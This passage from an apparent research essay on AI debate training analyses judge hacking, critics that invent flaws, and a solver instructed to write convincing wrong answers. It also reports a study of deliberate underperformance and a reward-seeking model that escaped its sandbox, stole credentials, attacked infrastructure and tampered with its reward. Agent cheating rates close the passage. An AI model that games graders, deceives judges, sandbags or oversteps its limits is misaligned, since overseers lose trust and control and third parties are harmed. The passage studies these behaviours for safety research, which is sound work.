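The first term is the chance that no draw is better, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. The calculation is nested. It first finds the judge's average score for each solution after the critic has chosen, and the solver then chooses among the solutions by those scores. This is a softer form of the max-min game because each player usually, but not always, picks its best option.

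We can work through a small tree with the earlier counting problem, where 47 is correct and 53 is wrong. Each solution has two possible critiques, and the scores are invented.

| | Answer 47 | Answer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score with no critique | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Score after the weaker critique | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score after the stronger critique | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average, critic choosing at random | 0.70 | 0.55 |
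| Average, critic using best-of-2 | 0.65 | 0.375 |

Best-of-2 from a pool of two keeps the better item with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75. In the last row, the critic therefore uses its stronger critique three times out of four, and the score of 53 becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.375.

If the solver also uses best-of-2, it gives the correct answer only 25% of the time without a critic, because 53 has the higher score. With a critic that chooses at random, 47 has the higher score and the solver is right 75% of the time. Improving the critic widens the gap between the scores from 0.15 to 0.275, but the solver is still right 75% of the time because the order of the scores does not change.

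A better critic would improve the solver's accuracy if a random critic left the wrong answer, 53, with the higher score. Suppose the stronger critique lowered 53's score only to 0.50 and the weaker one left it at 0.95. With a random critic, 53 would average 0.725, just above 47's 0.70. With a best-of-2 critic, 53 would average about 0.61, below 47's 0.65, and the solver's accuracy would rise from 25% to 75%.

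### What selecting better critiques achieved

With no critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, the usual sign of judge hacking. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reduced the hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. But choosing the critic's best critiques rather than random ones barely changed average accuracy on any of the three tasks.

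Arcadia Alignment do not rule out a benefit from better critics. A small benefit would have been hard to detect, because the random critic often left little room for improvement and the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques. They also saw larger effects on individual questions. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because it favoured critiques that gave a specific input on which the program would fail. On another problem, no critique found such an input, and selecting the most convincing critiques made the solver less accurate.

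One of the successful cases is less reassuring than it looks. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The solver guessed the formula

$$NM(NM+N-1)$$

from the single example it was given. The selected critique tried two arms of length 1. It said that the right answer was 4 but the formula gave 6, and the judge's score for the solution dropped to zero. In fact the right answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average. The critic had found a real failure but supported it with a wrong number.

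An alternative critique tried the same input, miscalculated the correct answer as 6 and concluded that the formula worked there. After reading that critique, the judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. Selection picked the more persuasive critique, which this time also pointed to a real error. The judges in these experiments answered with a single word and could not work through the calculation first. On the programming problems, though, the results changed little when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before answering.

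A follow-up comment on the study distinguishes two uses of extra critiques: averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques, which makes it less noisy, and finding the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging critique added little except on the programming problems with replies. In the small tree, averaging over the two critiques was already enough to put 47 ahead.

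### Frozen critics in training

Kenton and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that training the critic together with the solver is essential. They report that in preliminary training runs, critics that stayed frozen while the solver learned did no better than direct judging and may have done worse.

They report this result in a single sentence that also covers the runs that allowed draws. They give no figures and do not describe the frozen critics or explain how a draw affected the rewards. If a draw gave each player half a point, a critic could gain reward by conceding, but a solver could also gain reward for a wrong answer that left the judge undecided. The failure of draws is therefore weak evidence about frozen critics, and the evidence on frozen critics themselves is too brief to settle the question alone.

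Still, we have good reason to expect a frozen critic to fail eventually. If the critic never changes, the judge's score for a solution, averaged over the critiques that critic might write, depends only on the solution. The solver is then training against a fixed source of reward, as in direct judging, but with a better judge. It can learn which flaws this critic overlooks and write solutions that contain them, whereas a critic that keeps learning might start to notice those flaws.

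Best-of-N would probably miss this. Choosing the best of 20 samples can make any particular output at most 20 times as probable. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains an invented approval from the judge. Best-of-20 could raise that to at most one in 500, so a pool of 50 solutions would usually contain none. In the DeepMind baseline, training made such approvals nearly universal. Arcadia Alignment's null result therefore applies to mild pressure on the solver, and Arcadia itself suggests that training the critic might start to matter once the solver learns to exploit an ordinary critic.

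The models also differed. Arcadia Alignment's critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than the judges from the start, so it could already supply information they lacked. DeepMind's solver began slightly below its judge on the mathematics problems. If the frozen critics had similar ability, they would not have met Elasky and colleagues' first condition, and we would expect them to add little. A critic that shared the solver's parameters would improve as the solver learned mathematics. On this view, the critic has to keep up with the solver but may not need a reward for defeating it.

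Noise may also be a problem. In the DeepMind training method, all eight verdicts on a solution concern the same critique, so averaging them does not remove the effect of getting a good or bad critique by chance. Arcadia Alignment's scores used up to 50 critiques per solution. A frozen critic might do better in training if the solver's reward were averaged over several critiques, although this would take more compute.

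To separate these explanations, researchers could train three solvers with the same learning rate and the same amount of solver data. The first would face a frozen critic, the second a critic trained to win, and the third a copy of the current solver, prompted to criticise but not rewarded for it. If the third solver did as well as the second, the critic would only need to keep pace with the solver as it improves. Developers could then avoid rewarding the critic for attacking correct answers, which taught the critics in DeepMind's and Wells and colleagues' experiments to make spurious critiques. If only the second solver stayed accurate, the adversarial reward would be adding something that a capable critic lacks without that training.

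## Whether models return to the intended task after being set against it

A solver may do the intended task under a faulty judge because earlier training left it inclined to do tasks as people describe them, or because honest work is the easiest way to earn reward. The difference matters because the incentive to work honestly lasts only until the solver finds an easier way to earn reward. In several experiments relevant to this question, researchers set a model against the intended task, through instructions or training, and looked at what it did afterwards.

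### What would tell a leaning from an incentive

Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as honest work also earns the most reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but one would have to move the coin to discover this, because the training score could not show it.

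The equivalent test with a faulty judge is to reward cheating more than honest work while keeping the task description the same. A solver with a strong leaning toward the intended task would keep doing it, at least for a while, but one that had only followed the incentive would start to cheat. The cheat also has to be easy to find, because a solver that never discovers it looks honest under either explanation. This was a problem in the word game, where an extra reward for fooling the overseer affected trained solvers less than it affected a direct search, and a leaning toward the task was only one possible reason.

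Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs. One could run a similar test on debate by teaching one copy of a solver that the judge favours short proofs and another that it favours long ones. If the two copies then wrote different proofs for the same problems, they would be adjusting to the judge. If their proofs stayed the same, a tendency that doesn't depend on the judge would be the better explanation.

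### Telling the solver to answer wrongly

Kenton and colleagues (2026) instructed the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. They told it to solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, choose one subtle mistake that would change the answer, and present the flawed solution as if it were sincere. The judge had its usual prompt, and the solver still earned reward whenever the judge accepted its answer.

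They ran this with the normal judge and with the weakened one, which could not reason at length. In one run with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to cause a wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

| Judge | Critic | Result for a solver told to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Accuracy recovered, then the solver hacked the judge |
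| Normal | Normal | Accuracy recovered and held up better |
| Weakened | None | Accuracy rose, then the solver hacked the judge |
| Weakened | Normal | Accuracy recovered and held up better |
| Weakened | Told to mislead | Peak accuracy about the same as in ordinary debate, but worse verdicts |

In every protocol, accuracy started much lower than usual and then rose to a peak close to that of solvers with ordinary instructions. Early in training, the solver jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and it sometimes revealed its instruction to answer wrongly with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

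Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. This is plausible because a solver that followed the prompt had already worked out the right answer before planning the mistake, so it could earn the reward by leaving the mistake out. To deceive the judge, it also had to find an error that changed the answer and that the judge would miss.

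But an existing tendency to answer correctly could also explain the recovery. The instruction to answer wrongly was only text in the prompt, so the model's parameters still contained whatever earlier training had taught it about solving mathematics problems, and even a little training might have restored the tendency. A run with the same instruction but random rewards would help separate the explanations, because it would remove the incentive to be correct. If accuracy still recovered, the judge's verdicts could not be the cause.

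The solver's relapse is more informative than its recovery. With no critic, it went back to honest work and then abandoned it again to hack the judge, although nobody had changed the reward. A strong leaning towards honest work should have prevented the relapse or at least slowed it down. Incentives better explain this behaviour, and also why training overrode the good instruction in the "Honest Broker" prompt.

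Under the weakened judge, a solver told to deceive took longer to start hacking than one with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think it spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard the prompt. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from hacking. The wording of the deceptive prompt may also have contributed to the delay. It told the solver to work out the correct answer first and to give no sign that anything was wrong, and both instructions could have discouraged the invented approvals that spread in the ordinary runs. A prompt with the same two instructions but no request for a wrong answer would test this.

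### The critic that kept inventing flaws

The critic told to mislead did not return to honest criticism during training. At first it was vague and pedantic, and it often missed obvious errors or accepted plainly wrong mathematics. Later it claimed to find arithmetic errors and other flaws that did not exist, and the weakened judge believed many of these claims.

This follows from the critic's reward, which rises with every rejection. Defending a wrong solution as instructed lowers the critic's reward, so training should weaken that behaviour. But when the solution is correct, the reward encourages the critic to follow its instruction and invent a flaw. As more of the solver's solutions become correct, the critic therefore has less reason to depart from its instruction. A critic with the normal prompt also bluffed when it faced the weakened judge, so the instruction probably aggravated an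 existing problem.

The solver's accuracy improved about as much as with a normal critic, even though the verdicts were worse. This can happen if the false objections hurt correct and wrong solutions about equally. Debate also relies on the players not cooperating against the judge.

### When training has set the model against the task

Kenton and colleagues call their prompts a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. Learned misbehaviour could be harder to reverse.

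As before, let p be the solver's accuracy, and let T and F be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If training adjusts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), in the direction that raises the average reward, each step changes them in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(T-F)$$

The solver can recover only if it sometimes answers correctly and the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Learning speed scales with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the solver answers correctly. This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.2 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, which makes learning roughly 160 times slower. A solver that occasionally fails to follow an instruction to be wrong produces some correct answers for training to reinforce, but one that has thoroughly learned to be wrong may not.

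The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained a model to underperform deliberately on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, then tried to restore its performance using weaker models as supervisors.

Reinforcement learning alone failed almost every time. When a weaker model supplied the reward, the solver learned to write convincing wrong answers, and nearly all of the runs on mathematics produced no real improvement. In the formula, these answers raise F until T − F is close to zero or negative. Training on a few questions with verified answers avoided that problem but also failed, because the model hardly ever produced a correct answer, meaning p was too small.

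Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked much better. The model first learned to imitate the weak supervisor's answers, and the two stages together recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance, even with the weakest supervisor. According to The Decoder, imitation disrupted the model's pattern of wrong answers, so it produced correct ones that reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

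These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could, the share of performance recovered under the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. A model can therefore return to the task during training without doing so in deployment. The researchers had also induced the underperformance artificially, and it may be shallower than underperformance that a model developed on its own.

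The difference between the two experiments probably reflects the supervisors' relative strength as well as prompting versus training. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge was about as good at the problems as the solver was when training began. The supervisors in the other experiment were much weaker than the model they were trying to restore, which would have made T − F smaller from the start.

None of the methods that The Decoder describes used a critic. A critic that pointed out real errors would lower F, so it might help against convincing wrong answers, but it could do little about a small p. If a solver never tries the correct answer, training has nothing to reinforce, even with perfect criticism. Debate would therefore probably also need an imitation stage first.

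### Cheating when a grader is visible

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used reward to set a model against its tasks. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training in which they knew it could cheat. They consider the result a plausible picture of what training could produce if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

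The model learned to cheat during training and went further in later tests. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it broke out of the isolated system it was supposed to work in, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' infrastructure to get the answer key. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests, so the training very probably caused the change.

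The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research, or gain reward beyond the task at hand. According to a discussion of the study on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused harmful requests from ordinary users but complied when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

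This model's behavior seems to have reflected both a tendency to refuse harmful requests and an incentive to earn reward. It pursued the reward when it could see a grader. Without one, it had no reward to gain by either cheating or refusing harmful requests, so the refusals presumably came from earlier training. That tendency was too weak to hold when a reward favored the opposite behavior. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests give little sign that anything is wrong with the model.

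Debate experiments should test whether a solver behaves the same when its prompt doesn't mention a judge or an opponent. Kenton and colleagues' ordinary prompt told the solver that a judge would evaluate its solution and that an opponent would look for errors. After training, developers would use the solver's first answers with no judge or opponent present. If the solver's honesty depended on being told about an opponent, removing those lines from the prompt might change its behaviour. This would be easy to test on solvers that have already gone through the training.

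Findings from other studies differ on how far learned cheating spreads. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage work on a safety study. Later training from human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training in which a model cheated without such serious effects. The hints may explain some of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

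In the earlier Anthropic experiment, prompts that allowed cheating during training greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. The researchers' theory is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with wider wrongdoing. The runs in which Kenton and colleagues told the solver to answer wrongly may also have affected its wider behaviour, because the reward taught it to disobey its instructions. The disobedience was welcome in that case, but nobody has measured whether it made the solver more likely to ignore other instructions.

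The kind of grader may also affect what carries over. Astral Codex Ten reports a comment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who distinguishes automatic graders from graders that apply looser written criteria. A model can hack the first kind outright, but it can only flatter or otherwise influence the second. As the blog understands him, models treat people more like the second kind. If he is right, habits learned from persuading a language-model judge could carry over to users more easily than tricks learned against test programs. Judge hacking would then be a concern even if outright cheating stayed confined to graded tasks, but the idea is untested.

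### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests released models for this kind of behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with software tools) cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

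The table shows some of the rates from late 2026. Gray Swan's page gives the figure for Gemini 4 Neon, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the others.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
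| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These tests do not compare training protocols. The models differ in size, data, rewards and safeguards, so gaps between their rates are not evidence for debate or against direct judging. Even the two Google models' rates are almost 55 percentage points apart.

The rates also do not distinguish a model's inclination from its response to incentives. A model might rarely cheat because its developer removed the flawed tasks from training, because other training taught it to respect the purpose of a task, or because it did not find the shortcuts in these scenarios. Average rates hide whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% average as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario, but the first may have a single weakness that its developer could fix.

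Instructions alone probably do not explain the low rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. Finding out whether debate training makes a difference would require giving a test like Gray Swan's to solvers trained from the same model, some with a critic and some without.
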